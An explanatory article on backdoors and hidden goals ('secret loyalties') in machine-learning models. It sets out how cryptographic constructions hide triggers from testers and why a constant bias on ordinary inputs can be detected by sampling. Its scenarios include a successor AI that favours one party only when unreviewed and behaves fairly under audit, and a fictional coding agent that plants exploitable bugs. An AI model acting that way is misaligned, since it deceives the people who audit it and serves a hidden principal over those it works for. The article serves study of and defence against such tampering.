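# Hidden goals that act on ordinary inputs and the limits of cryptographic undetectability

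## Background: backdoors, hidden goals and what "undetectable" means

A backdoor in a machine-learning model is a planted mechanism that changes the model's output when a particular feature, the trigger, appears in the input. A hidden goal is an undisclosed objective that influences a model's outputs, with or without a trigger. For example, a shopping assistant that quietly favours one manufacturer in every comparison has a hidden goal that works without a trigger. Since 2022, cryptographers have had proofs that a dishonest trainer can hide a backdoor from every test that runs in a feasible amount of time. Can cryptography also hide a goal that influences everyday answers?

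### Two parties and one successor

Suppose two parties, A and B, have competing claims to water, land and computing power. They commission a shared successor, an AI that will settle their disputes once both have agreed to be bound by it. In most disputes, one party has the stronger case. Others are balanced, meaning that swapping the names of A and B in the case file would change nothing relevant, and an honest successor rules for each party in half of those. But A's engineers did much of the training, and B suspects that they biased the successor in A's favor.

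Dai (2008), in the mailing-list post *trade or merge?*, suggested this arrangement as a way for AI systems to cooperate. Two AIs could build a third to optimise a weighted average of their utility functions (the numerical rankings of outcomes that guide their choices), then hand it all their information and assets. Dai expected this to work better than ordinary trade because each side would have to verify the new AI only once, during construction, instead of monitoring an agent indefinitely.

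The whole proposal depends on that check. Dai thought it would be easier than proving what source code an existing AI is running, which is plausible if somebody wrote down the system's objective. But current models acquire their behaviour from training data, as Banerjee and Aarne point out in their survey of attacks on AI systems (*AI Integrity*, 2026). B therefore has to test the successor, because no line of code states what it is for.

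### What a bank can and cannot check

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022), which formally defined undetectable backdoors, opens with a smaller version of B's problem. In its hypothetical example, a bank pays an outside company, Snoogle, to train a classifier that approves or refuses loans based on a customer's name, age, income, address and requested amount.

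The bank can easily check accuracy. It sets aside some past applications whose correct answers it knows, runs the classifier on them and counts the mistakes. If Snoogle promised 95% accuracy and delivered 90%, 1,000 applications will produce about 100 mistakes instead of 50. Chance would typically move the expected count of 50 by about seven in either direction, so the bank will notice the shortfall even if it doesn't know the cause.

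Those applications are ordinary inputs, meaning they come from the distribution the model is meant to serve, which a tester can also sample. If one real application in 50 comes from a farmer, a sample of 1,000 should contain about 20 from farmers. The check works because the sample resembles the applications the bank will receive.

Testing can easily miss a fault that appears only on rare inputs. Suppose a bank's classifier misbehaves on one application in ten million. A test on 1,000 applications has about one chance in ten thousand of finding the fault, and the bank would need to test roughly 30 million for a 95% chance. The bank can't shorten the search by testing only suspicious applications, because it doesn't know what a suspicious one looks like.

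In the scenario that Goldwasser and colleagues describe, if Snoogle planted the fault, it knows how to alter any customer's profile very slightly, for instance in the last digits of the requested amount, so that the classifier approves the loan. It could then sell this as a "profile-cleaning" service. For example, an applicant who wanted 20,000 might learn to ask for 20,013 (the figures are only illustrative). Honest customers would almost never make the right alteration by accident, and each further bit of the profile that the pattern occupies halves the chance.

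Goldwasser and colleagues formally define a backdoor as a pair of algorithms. The first replaces honest training and returns a classifier and a key, which is secret information that Snoogle keeps. The second takes any customer's input and the key, and returns a nearby input on which the classifier gives the opposite answer. The construction uses digital signatures to supply the key, but the claim that nobody without the key can detect the backdoor needs to be made precise first.

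### A precise sense of "undetectable"

Testers can have black-box or white-box access to a model. A black-box tester chooses inputs and reads outputs. For example, B submits 500 invented disputes and gets back 500 rulings. A white-box tester has the model's weights and full description. If the successor has ten billion weights, B receives all of them and can compute anything from them that time allows. This includes running the model, so a white-box tester can do everything a black-box tester can and more.

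A distinguisher is an algorithm that tries to tell an honest model from an altered one. It receives a model, with one kind of access or the other, and outputs either "altered" or "honest". Its advantage is the difference between two probabilities:

| Pr[it outputs "altered" for an altered model] − Pr[it outputs "altered" for an honest model] |

A distinguisher that outputs "altered" for 530 of 1,000 altered models and for 500 of 1,000 honest ones has an advantage of about 0.03. A distinguisher that always outputs "altered" identifies every altered model but has an advantage of zero, because it also gives that output for every honest one.

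Both probabilities range over many models, because training involves random choices and the same honest procedure yields a different model on every run. The definition compares the models that honest training could have produced with those that the dishonest procedure could have produced. An altered model has to pass for a random draw from the honest models, but it doesn't have to match any particular one. The honest models are therefore the reference with which a tester compares the model at hand. In the bank's case everyone knows which algorithm Snoogle was supposed to run, but it is less obvious that B will always know what the honest models look like.

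Cryptographers require the advantage to be negligible, which means smaller than one over any polynomial in the security parameter n (the length of the key) once n is large enough. For example, 2⁻ⁿ is negligible. It stays below 1/n³ from n = 10 onwards and below 1/n¹⁰ from n = 59 onwards. A constant advantage of 0.05 is not negligible, because it exceeds 1/n for every n above 20.

Strictly speaking, "negligible" describes a sequence of ever larger systems, not any single system. A given successor with a given key length yields a specific number, and someone still has to decide whether that number is small enough to ignore. The asymptotic definition is still useful because the attacker controls n. Lengthening the key from 100 bits to 101 takes the attacker very little extra effort but doubles the work of anyone trying to guess it.

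Two distributions are computationally indistinguishable when every polynomial-time distinguisher has only negligible advantage. (Polynomial time means the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of n; a test needing n³ steps takes a million steps at n = 100.) A backdoor is cryptographically undetectable when honest and altered models are indistinguishable in this sense, given a standard assumption that some mathematical problem is hard. The lecture notes *Backdoors in ML Models* (Vaikuntanathan, Choi and Wu, 2026) state the condition for both kinds of access and give the distinguisher the training data as well.

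The definition allows the honest and altered models to have different output distributions, as long as no efficient test can find the difference. The difference may be one that an unlimited search would expose, because the definition only considers efficient tests. It leaves out a tester who tries every 100-bit key, for example, which would take some 40 trillion years at a billion keys a second.

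Goldwasser and colleagues also define a weaker guarantee that covers only averages. It allows the expected value of certain statistics, such as the model's error rate, to differ between honest and altered models by at most some ε. If ε = 0.01 and an honest classifier errs on 7% of applications, the altered one could err on 6% to 8%. Goldwasser and colleagues include this version for completeness and prove the stronger ones, but it is the closest to what the bank did with its 1,000 applications and to what B would do with a stack of balanced disputes.

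### Passwords, constant tilts and well-chosen moments

A's engineers could have tampered with the successor in several ways, and the word "backdoor" fits some of them badly.

They might have installed a password, a long string that makes the successor rule for A whenever a case file contains it. Without the string, the successor rules evenly, whether over ten balanced cases or ten million. This is like the bank's situation, with the string in place of the adjusted loan amount.

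They might instead have given the successor a constant bias that needs no trigger, so that it rules for A in 55 of every 100 balanced cases, whatever the size of the case and whether or not anyone is watching. Banerjee and Aarne put the political counterpart, a model with a uniform ideological slant, at the mild end of their scale. They consider it straightforward to detect because an evaluator can keep prompting the model on sensitive topics until the pattern shows. They also concede that people disagree about what a neutral answer would be. That disagreement doesn't arise in the dispute example, where a neutral judge would rule for A in half of the balanced cases.

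Alternatively, the successor might want A to win but favour it only when a whole river basin is at stake and nobody will review the decision. It would rule evenly on small matters and on anything that resembles an audit. A might then win 5,003 of 10,000 balanced cases, including the six largest. Banerjee and Aarne regard this as the most severe long-term threat of the three, because scheming is hard to detect.

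Much of the recent literature calls such goals secret loyalties. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, a paper for the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, applies the term to a model whose outputs or actions advance the interests of a specific actor, the principal, without disclosure to operators, auditors or users. *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning*, a research note from the organisation Forethought, describes a loyalty without a password as one that the model pursues "all the time". This description is ambiguous, because a model can pursue a goal all the time but act on it only twice a year. It fits both the successor that waits for the river basin and the one that leans towards A in every case, though B's test disputes are much more likely to expose the second.

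Behaviour that depends on a trigger is not necessarily rare. Banerjee and Aarne open with a fictional attack set in 2028, in which a coding agent inserts exploitable bugs whenever it recognises the comment conventions of American software. American programmers supply this trigger unintentionally in their everyday work, so the altered behaviour appears on ordinary inputs. Banerjee and Aarne add that attackers who feared such frequent activation could use a random string instead. A tester who samples ordinary inputs is more likely to find the behaviour the more often those inputs set it off, so a common trigger leaves the attacker about as exposed as having no trigger.

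Hidden mechanisms also differ in what they do once active. *A research agenda for secret loyalties*, a summary of a longer paper on the subject, sorts loyalties along two dimensions. The first is how the loyalty is activated, which ranges from a narrow trigger to continuous assessment of every interaction for opportunities. The second is what the model then does, which ranges from a single action that the attacker specified in advance, such as inserting a given vulnerability, to whatever action the model judges would serve the principal best. The dimensions are independent, so a password can switch on either a fixed response or a loyalty that the model serves by choosing its own actions.

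An attacker who fixes a model's behaviour in advance has to foresee the situations in which it will be used. A rule such as "If the string appears, rule for A" does not help A in a case where A gains nothing from a favourable ruling. If the attacker instead gives the model the goal of advancing A's interests, the model can work out how to do so from its information about A and the case. The successor could then postpone a hearing until B's evidence is out of date, or decide a trivial case for B in words that will help A in a larger case later. Counting rulings would not reveal the purpose of the delay, and would record the trivial case as a win for B. Banerjee and Aarne attribute the difference mainly to the model's capability, not the method of attack. The same poisoned training data that gives a weak model a simple bias might give a stronger one a goal that it pursues strategically.

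Similar behaviour has already appeared in a public product, apparently without anyone having planted it. In July 2025 observers found that Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, consulted Musk's stated views before answering some politically sensitive questions. *A research agenda for secret loyalties* reports xAI's explanation that the behaviour was unintended and came from the model's knowledge of who had made it. The behaviour needed no password and was openly visible in how the model handled questions that ordinary users ask.

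The bank could face the same problem if a trainer makes its model misclassify a chosen group, such as everyone from one postcode. Vaikuntanathan and colleagues distinguish this from the more powerful ability to flip the decision on any input at will. The undetectability results in their notes concern mechanisms built around a secret that the attacker keeps. Misclassifying a postcode involves no such secret. If a tenth of the bank's customers live there, about 100 of its 1,000 test applications come from that postcode, and the classifier gets them wrong.

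## Where the proofs of undetectability depend on rare triggers

Before introducing signatures, Goldwasser and colleagues describe a simpler backdoor that almost works. The attacker divides the numbers in an input into n groups and picks a secret string of n bits. The altered network checks whether each group contains an odd or even number of non-negative values. If all n answers match the secret string, the network returns whatever verdict the attacker wrote into the input. Otherwise, it returns the original verdict. An input matches by chance with probability 2⁻ⁿ. The attacker can make any input match by changing the sign of at most one number in each group.

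The network has to contain the secret string to check for it. A white-box tester can therefore read the string from the weights and produce as many triggering inputs as they like.

### What a tester would have to forge

Digital signatures let a network check whether an input was signed with a secret key, without the network containing that key. A signature scheme has three algorithms. Key generation produces a signing key, which its owner keeps secret, and a matching verification key, which the owner can publish. The signing algorithm uses the signing key and a message to produce a signature. The verification algorithm takes the verification key, a message and a purported signature, and accepts or rejects. Someone who has only the verification key can check signatures but can't feasibly produce a valid one for a new message, even after seeing signatures on other messages of their choice.

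To plant this backdoor in the successor, A's engineers would treat each case file as three parts: the text, one bit that names a winner, and a block of a few hundred bits that could pass for formatting codes. They would add a routine that checks whether the block is a valid signature on the text and the bit. If it is, the successor rules for the party that the bit names. If not, it rules as it would have without the routine. A can then win any case by signing the file, which changes only the bit and the block.

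Now suppose B has a test that finds, with probability 1%, a case file on which the altered successor and the original give different rulings. A forger could use this test to break the signature scheme. The forger needs only the verification key to add the checking routine to an honest model, and then runs B's test on the result. The honest and altered models differ only on files with valid signatures, so whenever the test succeeds, it returns a file containing a valid signature that the forger could not otherwise have made. A 1% chance of forgery is not negligible, so if the scheme is secure, B's test can't exist. A black-box tester who never submits a file with a valid signature gets the same answers the original would have given, and so can't tell the two apart.

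Most of this still holds if B can read the weights. The forger built the whole model and could give all of it to the test, so B still can't find a file on which the rulings differ. But B can see that the successor contains a signature check, which an honest successor wouldn't need. This is why Goldwasser and colleagues claim only black-box undetectability for the construction. They also note that further training usually leaves the check in place. The check gives the same answer on every unsigned input, so gradient descent (the standard method of adjusting weights to reduce errors) doesn't adjust it.

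### Rare in the data, or hard for anyone to find

A rare trigger does not by itself make a backdoor hard to find. Suppose the bank's classifier approves every request for exactly 77,777, and one applicant in a million asks for that amount. A sample of 1,000 past applications will almost certainly contain no such request, but a black-box tester can choose inputs. If the bank takes an applicant whom the classifier would normally refuse any loan and submits every whole amount from 1 to 100,000, it will get 99,999 refusals and one approval, which reveals the trigger.

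The signature proof requires that nobody can efficiently find a trigger by any method, which implies that triggers are rare. One method is to draw a single ordinary input at random. If one real application in 10,000 carried a valid signature, however long the key, this method would forge a signature with probability 1/10,000. That probability isn't negligible, so the scheme would be insecure. The share of ordinary inputs that carry a valid signature must therefore be negligible. The same reasoning applies to past loan applications, invented disputes, random strings and any other distribution that a tester can sample.

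The samples must come from a source other than the key holder. Once Snoogle has sold its profile-cleaning service to a twentieth of the bank's customers, a twentieth of incoming applications will carry valid signatures. The signature scheme is still secure, because Snoogle made those signatures with its own key and nobody forged any.

Goldwasser and colleagues reach a similar conclusion from the definition of undetectability, without relying on signatures. If honest training yields accurate classifiers, an undetectable backdooring procedure must too, or the bank could tell them apart by checking their accuracy. They write that the backdoored inputs must therefore have "vanishing density" in the data distribution. For example, a backdoor that reversed correct verdicts on 3% of ordinary applications would raise the error rate by three percentage points. A tester can estimate other quantities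 besides accuracy from a sample in the same way.

### A backdoor in the random numbers

The white-box backdoor in the same paper adds no routine that a tester could notice. It applies to random Fourier features, a training method for networks with one hidden layer. Each hidden unit takes the inner product of the input x and a random vector g (the sum of the products of their matching entries), adds a random offset b, and returns cos(2π(⟨g, x⟩ + b)). Training keeps g and b fixed and sets only each unit's weight in a final sum, whose sign determines the classification.

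An honest trainer draws the entries of every g from a standard normal distribution. A dishonest one first picks a secret vector s, then draws each g so that ⟨g, s⟩ is very close to a half-integer such as −0.5, 1.5 or 2.5. Adding s to an input then shifts the angle in every cosine by an odd number of half-turns, which reverses the cosine's sign. For example, a unit at 0.2 of a turn returns 0.31, and after a shift of 2.5 turns it returns −0.31. The sum therefore changes sign, and so does the verdict. The vector s can have very few non-zero entries, such as 100 out of 10,000, so the altered input stays close to the original.

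The trainer uses the client's data and runs the prescribed algorithm, tampering only with the random numbers. The g vectors cluster in thin layers along a secret direction s. In directions perpendicular to s they look like ordinary normal draws, and a tester who doesn't know s has no feasible way to find it. Goldwasser and colleagues rely on an earlier proof that telling these vectors apart from normal draws is at least as hard as finding approximately shortest vectors in a lattice, a regular grid of points in many dimensions. Cryptographers use the same problem as a basis for encryption meant to withstand quantum computers.

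The proof also covers behaviour on ordinary inputs. If networks with the backdoor approved measurably more loans than honest ones, someone with a batch of vectors of unknown origin could train a network on them, count its approvals on a sample of applications and tell from the count how the vectors were generated. That would solve the lattice problem. Unlike the altered model in the signature construction, the backdoored network does not copy a particular original's decisions. It may disagree with an honest network about many individual applications, as two honest networks might, but no efficient computation can find a systematic difference between backdoored and honest networks.

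It is also harder to say which inputs contain the trigger. Every input is the altered version of another point, the one you get by subtracting s, and neither looks unusual on its own. But ordinary data will almost never contain two applications that differ by exactly s.

The key is easy to steal, because anyone who sees one application before and after the alteration can subtract one from the other and recover s. A more serious problem, which Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) point out in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, is that someone without the key can efficiently produce adversarial inputs (inputs chosen to mislead the model) stronger than those the key provides. So the 2022 proof shows that nobody can feasibly detect the tampering, but it doesn't show that the tampering gives the attacker an ability that others lack.

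### What a key adds when the models barely differ

The construction by Bogdanov and colleagues comes with a proof that the key is valuable. Their networks begin with a layer that compresses an input of n whole numbers into m numbers by multiplying it by a matrix A. The entries of A are random normal draws that stay fixed during training. The network can have many further layers, provided that these don't stretch or shrink distances too much. The attacker picks a secret vector z whose entries are all +1 or −1, then draws each row of A at random subject to the condition that its product with z is almost zero. This gives

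A(x + z) = Ax + Az ≈ Ax,

so the network produces nearly the same output for x and for x + z, even though every number in the input has changed.

This backdoor makes different inputs produce almost identical outputs, whereas Snoogle's made similar inputs produce opposite outputs. An attacker could use it to get a false match or avoid a true one in a system that compares images. As a small demonstration, Bogdanov and colleagues trained a network on pictures of clothing. The network placed an ankle boot and its altered version significantly closer together than it placed two ordinary ankle boots.

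An honest matrix almost certainly has vectors like z as well. With n = 10,000 and m = 100 there are 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ candidates, enough for some of them to give a product close to zero with all 100 rows by coincidence. But finding one in a given matrix is infeasible under standard assumptions about lattices. The attacker avoids the search by choosing z first and the matrix second. The key is therefore knowledge of a coincidence that an honest network would contain anyway. With it, the attacker can find a partner for every input, while nobody else can feasibly find even one pair whose outputs are nearly as close. (With unlimited time anyone could try all the candidates, and the key would be worth nothing.)

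This also explains why the models barely differ. Choosing z first makes matrices with many suitable vectors more likely than matrices with few, but this has little effect because nearly all matrices have about the same number. Bogdanov and colleagues measure the remaining difference by total variation distance, which is the largest advantage any distinguisher can achieve with unlimited time, and show that it is at most about √(m/n), ignoring logarithmic factors. The rest of the training is identical, so the bound also applies to everything the network does. Suppose the distance were 0.03 and honest training produced a successor that leaned towards A in one run out of 100. The dishonest procedure would then produce one in at most four runs out of 100.

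Unlike cryptographic undetectability, this guarantee holds even against testers with unlimited time, but its √(m/n) bound shrinks too slowly to be negligible, as the cryptographic definition requires. Bogdanov and colleagues give a fast test that comes close to the bound. It adds up the squares of every entry in the matrix. With n = 10,000 and m = 100, the total averages 1,000,000 for an honest matrix and about 999,900 for an altered one, while chance typically moves either total by about 1,400. Answering "altered" whenever the total is below 999,950 gives the tester an advantage of about 0.03. Repeating the calculation doesn't help, because A delivers only one matrix and its total is the same every time. This limit doesn't apply to a test that counts rulings, because B can submit new disputes to the successor as often as it likes.

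### Spotting a trigger when it arrives

In all these constructions the tester receives a model without any hint about which input matters. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024), from the Alignment Research Center, an AI-safety research organisation, studies the easier task of deciding whether one particular input is activating a backdoor, which it defines as a game. An attacker chooses a distribution of inputs and an honest function f that answers yes or no and belongs to an agreed class of functions. A trigger is then drawn at random from the distribution. The attacker responds with a second function f* from the same class, which gives the wrong answer on the trigger but agrees with f on all except a fraction ε of inputs. (Here ε is a share of inputs, not a shift in an average.) The defender receives either f with a random input or f*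 with the trigger, each with probability one half, and has to say which.

The trigger's randomness matters because an attacker who could choose the trigger could sometimes make the two situations look exactly alike, and then no defender could do better than guess.

How well the defender can do depends on the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension of the class, which measures how flexible its functions are. It is the largest number of inputs on which the class can produce every possible pattern of answers. For example, rules of the form "approve if income exceeds t" have a VC dimension of 1. For one applicant, t can be set to give either answer, but for two applicants with different incomes, no value of t approves the poorer and refuses the richer. Rules with both a lower and an upper limit have a VC dimension of 2.

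Christiano and colleagues prove that a defender with unlimited time can win with probability close to 1 exactly when ε is small compared with 1/(VC dimension). The defender wins by working out what f would have answered on the input in question. It collects the suspect function's answers on a limited number of random inputs, uses them to predict the answer on that input, repeats this with fresh samples and takes a majority vote. If the vote differs from the function's actual answer, the defender reports a backdoor.

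Suppose the VC dimension is 1,000 and f* differs from f on one input in a million. The defender can use samples of 200,000 inputs. Each sample has at most a one-in-five chance of including an input where the functions disagree. A prediction from that many clean examples is wrong at most 0.5% of the time, and the strategy wins about 98.5% of games. If the functions differ on one input in 1,000, the defender has to shrink the samples to about 200 inputs, which is too few to predict reliably in a class this flexible. No better strategy exists in general, because the attacker can concentrate the distribution on 1,000 inputs whose answers are independent and change just one answer.

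So for this defender a rarer backdoor is easier to catch. A function that differs from f on only a few inputs must be unusual, and a typical function fitted to the same data will not differ from f in the same way. The theorem helps B much less against a constant bias. A successor that rules for A in 55 of 100 balanced cases differs from an honest one in at least 5% of them, and the VC dimension of a large network is enormous. The theorem therefore guarantees B no better than a guess about whether the bias decided a particular ruling, though B might still establish from thousands of rulings that the bias exists.

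A defender with limited time can lose even when ε is tiny. To show this, Christiano and colleagues assume that indistinguishability obfuscation is possible. This technique rewrites a program so that nobody can efficiently tell which of two programs with identical behaviour it started from. Their attacker takes a function whose answers look random to anyone without its key and obfuscates it. For the backdoored version, the attacker replaces the key with one that gives every answer except the one on the trigger, hard-codes the opposite answer there, and obfuscates the result. The defender would need to know the right answer to notice that this one is wrong, and the modified key gives no usable information about it, so no polynomial-time defender does noticeably better than guessing. A defender with unlimited time would still win, because the two functions differ on only one input out of 2ⁿ.

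A 2024 construction also uses obfuscation. Bogdanov and colleagues say it extends white-box backdoors to some language models, but they consider it far from practical, partly because even the honest models have to contain obfuscated programs.

Some simple classes have a fast defence. A decision tree is a flowchart of yes-or-no questions that ends in an answer. In a tree with 1,000 endpoints, fewer than one random input in a million reaches an endpoint 30 questions deep. A change that affects very few inputs must involve an endpoint that deep in either the honest tree or the altered one. The defender can therefore count the questions a suspect input passes through and flag the input if there are too many.

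The game stipulates that ε is small. Christiano and colleagues are interested in the game as an analogy for deceptive alignment, the possibility that an AI learns to cooperate when it sees signs of training and stops cooperating when those signs are missing. In this analogy, f* misbehaves only on inputs that are rare in training. One argument for assuming that ε is small is that training would remove more frequent misbehaviour. Learning a function from a class with a VC dimension of 1,000 takes at least on the order of 1,000 examples. If the model misbehaved on one input in 100, a training run with 10,000 examples would include about 100 instances of the misbehaviour, each an opportunity to correct it. If it misbehaved on one input in 100 million, the run would probably include none.

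This argument assumes that whoever runs the training wants the misbehaviour gone. A's engineers would have no reason to mark a ruling for A in a balanced case as a mistake. A bias of 55 in 100 could therefore survive their training, and B would have to find it in the finished model.

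## The argument: a measurable effect on ordinary inputs is itself a test

A signature check stays hidden because nobody without the key can produce an input that sets it off. A constant tilt has no such protection. If A wins 55% of balanced cases, B only has to submit enough of them and count the rulings. The same reasoning applies to any hidden goal that meets four conditions:

1. The tester can sample the inputs on which the goal acts, and the model treats them as it would in real use.
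2. The tester can efficiently compute a score between 0 and 1 from an input and the model's output, and the goal raises the average of that score by ε.
3. The effect size ε is not negligible. For some polynomial p, it is at least 1/p(n) at arbitrarily large key lengths n.
4. The tester knows μ, the average score of an honest model.

Under these conditions, averaging the score over a number of inputs proportional to 1/ε² gives an efficient distinguisher, so the goal is not cryptographically undetectable. (If the goal lowers the score, the tester can use one minus the score instead.)

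### The proof

The tester draws k inputs independently, runs the model on each and averages the k scores. If the average is above μ + ε/2, halfway between the mean scores of an honest and an altered model, the tester outputs "altered". Otherwise it outputs "honest".

The tester makes a mistake only if chance moves the sample average by at least ε/2 in the wrong direction. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in probability, limits how often this happens. The average of k independent values between 0 and 1 exceeds its expected value by t or more with probability at most

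e^(−2kt²),

and the same limit applies to falling short by t or more. Setting t = ε/2 gives e^(−kε²/2). With k = 6/ε² inputs this is e^(−3), or just under 5%. The tester therefore outputs "altered" for at least 95% of altered models and at most 5% of honest ones, an advantage of at least 0.90.

The test is also efficient. Since ε is at least 1/p(n), the tester needs at most about 6p(n)² inputs, a polynomial number, and runs the model and calculates the score once for each. Undetectability requires every polynomial-time distinguisher to have a negligible advantage, so a test with an advantage of 0.90 violates it.

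The proof does not depend on which mathematical problems are hard, so better cryptography would not invalidate it. It also needs only black-box access.

A single case is enough to break the formal definition of undetectability. Suppose B submits one random balanced case and outputs "altered" if the successor rules for A. B will output "altered" for 55% of tilted successors and 50% of honest ones, an advantage of 0.05, which is not negligible. B can do this without knowing the honest average. But a 0.05 advantage is too small to justify rejecting a successor. To reach a verdict that is usually right, B has to set a threshold for how often a successor rules for A, which requires knowing the honest average. That average also has to be nearly the same across honest training runs. If some honest successors ruled for A in 45% of balanced cases and others in 55%, B couldn't distinguish a tilted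 successor from an honest one that ruled for A 55% of the time.

Goldwasser and colleagues also define a guarantee that lets certain averages differ by up to ε, which is therefore much weaker than undetectability. A model could satisfy it with ε = 0.01 and still fail their definition of black-box undetectability, because a tester could detect a shift of that size by sampling 60,000 inputs.

### How many cases B needs

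In the dispute example, the score is 1 when the successor rules for A and 0 when it rules for B. An honest successor's average score over balanced cases is exactly 1/2.

Hoeffding's inequality holds for every score between 0 and 1, so it overstates the number of cases needed for any particular one. For a score that behaves like a coin toss, the bell-curve approximation gives about 2.7/ε² cases for a 5% chance of error each way, compared with 6/ε² from Hoeffding's inequality. With a tilt of 0.05, that is 1,080 cases. An honest successor would rule for A in about 540 of them and a tilted one in about 594, so B would set the threshold at 567. Chance typically moves either count by about 16, and has only about a 5% chance of moving it the 27 needed to reach the threshold.

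| Effect size ε | Share of balanced cases A wins | Cases needed | Extra wins for A in those cases | Typical variation by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 55% | 1,080 | 54 | 16 |
| 0.01 | 51% | 27,000 | 270 | 82 |
| 0.001 | 50.1% | 2.7 million | 2,700 | 820 |

A tilt one-tenth the size takes 100 times as many cases to find. Over k cases, a tilt of size ε produces about εk extra wins, while chance variation grows only with √k. The extra wins stand out once εk is a few times larger than √k, which takes on the order of 1/ε² cases.

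B has to use different cases. If the successor always gives the same ruling on the same file, B learns no more from submitting one file 1,080 times than from submitting it once.

### When a hundredth as many samples would do

Small tilts take many samples to find because the number needed grows as 1/ε², but this scaling doesn't apply to every kind of tampering. Cryptographers have a version of the sampling test in which the number grows only as 1/ε.

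Russell, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting Subverted Random Oracles*, study what happens when an adversary supplies the program that computes a hash function, which turns any input into a random-looking string of fixed length. One of their examples is a computer that stores the hash of the administrator's password and accepts any input with the same hash. The adversary's program computes the hash correctly unless the input begins with a secret string z, in which case it returns whatever follows z. An attacker who has the stored hash can then log in without the password by typing z followed by that hash, because the program returns the stored hash.

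Black-box testing won't reveal this change, because testers have almost no chance of typing z. But Russell and colleagues note that if the program gave wrong answers on a non-negligible share of inputs, a polynomial-time black-box test would have a non-negligible chance of catching it. They think such tampering is easy enough to detect by simple sampling, so they consider only tampering on a negligible share of inputs.

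Unlike B, their tester can compare every output with the correct hash, so a single wrong answer proves the tampering. If the program is wrong on 1% of inputs, testing 300 random inputs will reveal at least one wrong answer about 95% of the time. B needs 27,000 balanced cases to find a tilt of 0.01, because even an honest successor rules for A in half of them and no single ruling proves a tilt.

Marcussen, Putterman and Vadhan (2024) explain in *Characterizing the Distinguishability of Product Distributions through Multicalibration* how the number of samples needed to distinguish two distributions depends on the distributions. The hybrid argument gives a simple bound on what k samples can reveal. It replaces k rulings from an honest successor with rulings from a tilted one, one at a time. If one ruling gives a tester an advantage of at most ε, each replacement adds at most ε, so k rulings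 give at most kε. For a tilt of 0.01, B therefore needs at least 90 cases for an advantage of 0.90. The bound doesn't rule out that 90 would be enough.

A more accurate measure is the Hellinger distance, which compares the square roots of probabilities. For two distributions that give outcome i the probabilities pᵢ and qᵢ, its square is

d² = ½ Σ (√pᵢ − √qᵢ)².

Because of the square roots, a given difference in probability adds more to d² when one of the probabilities is close to zero. Going from 0 to 0.01 changes the square root by 0.1, whereas going from 0.50 to 0.51 changes it by only 0.007. For two coins with probabilities 1/2 and 1/2 + ε of heads, d² is about ε²/2, but for an event that never happens compared with one that happens with probability ε, d² is about ε/2.

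The largest advantage that any tester can get from k samples, even with unlimited time, lies between 1 − e^(−kd²) and √(2kd²). The number of samples needed for a constant advantage is therefore proportional to 1/d², which is proportional to 1/ε² for a fair coin and 1/ε for an error that should never occur. With a tilt of 0.01, no tester can reach an advantage of 0.90 from fewer than about 8,100 rulings, by the upper limit, and the best tester is sure to reach it from about 46,000, by the lower limit. The table's figure of 27,000 is between these two numbers.

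B could exploit this difference by testing disputes where one party plainly has the stronger case, since B knows what those rulings should be. If an honest successor never got such cases wrong, and the altered one wrongly ruled for A in 1% of those that B should win, B would need only about 300 of these cases to detect the alteration. A's engineers would do better to put the tilt into balanced cases, where honest rulings already vary.

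The bounds apply to testers who see only the rulings. A tester who also reads the reasons given for each ruling, or examines the weights, may learn more from fewer cases.

### What is left for an undetectable goal

The theorem also limits what an attacker can gain. A cryptographically undetectable hidden goal can change the average of any score by at most a negligible amount if a tester can efficiently compute the score and can sample the inputs.

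The same is true of its total effect over any polynomial number of uses. If the successor decides N disputes, the expected total gain is Nε. If that total were at least one over some polynomial, ε would be at least one over N times that polynomial, which is also a polynomial, and B could detect the goal. For example, if ε is 2⁻¹⁰⁰ and the successor decides a billion disputes a year for a thousand years, A could expect about 10⁻¹⁸ extra wins in total.

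A signature trigger can have an equally tiny average effect and still be very useful to A, because A can win any dispute it chooses by signing the file. Suppose a random block of formatting codes has one chance in 2¹⁰⁰ of being a valid signature, and a valid signature always wins the case for A. A would have won half of the balanced cases anyway, so the tilt is 2⁻¹⁰¹, and finding it by counting rulings would take about 10⁶¹ cases. Lengthening the key enough to make a random valid signature 2¹⁰ times less likely would multiply that number by about a million, with almost no extra work for A.

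With a constant tilt, A gains only from cases like those B can sample. B needs 1,080 cases to find a tilt of 0.05, whatever the key length. A's engineers can make the tilt harder to find by making it smaller, but halving it also halves the extra wins and only quadruples the number of cases B needs.

The game that Christiano and colleagues use to study backdoors limits the average effect by definition. The altered function's answer may differ from the original's on at most a share ε of inputs, and a score can change only on those inputs, so no score's average can move by more than ε. Christiano and colleagues also suggest a version for functions with numerical outputs, which limits the average squared difference instead and so leaves more room for a constant shift. If the average squared difference may be one in a million, an attacker can shift every ordinary output by almost 0.001 and still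 have room for a large change on the trigger.

### The same result in watermarking

Watermarking researchers use the argument for a different purpose. A watermark is a hidden pattern that a model's owner puts into its outputs so that someone with the right key can later recognise them. The owner wants to be sure the pattern doesn't make the outputs worse.

A watermark is undetectable if no efficient tester without the keys can tell the watermarked model from the original, even when each of the tester's prompts can depend on earlier responses. In *SoK*, a survey of watermarking for AI-generated content, Zhao, Gunn and colleagues (2024) point out that an undetectable watermark must preserve quality under every efficiently computable measure. If it lowered the average on some measure by a noticeable amount, a tester could use that measure to tell the models apart. For example, if a watermark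 lowered the share of a model's programs that pass their tests from 80% to 78%, a tester could generate programs from both models, run the tests and compare the results. The definition gives the tester access to the original model, so the tester can estimate that model's average directly.

Without such a proof, owners have to rely on testing. Zhao and colleagues warn that experiments may miss the prompts on which a watermark does harm, and that the quality measure may be biased. A proof of undetectability covers every prompt and every efficient measure, including ones nobody has thought of yet.

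The argument also covers measures of many outputs taken together. Zhao and colleagues give the example of an image watermark that makes a model produce nothing but excellent pictures of dogs. Each picture would pass a quality check, so a guarantee about single responses can miss the bias, which shows only across several pictures.

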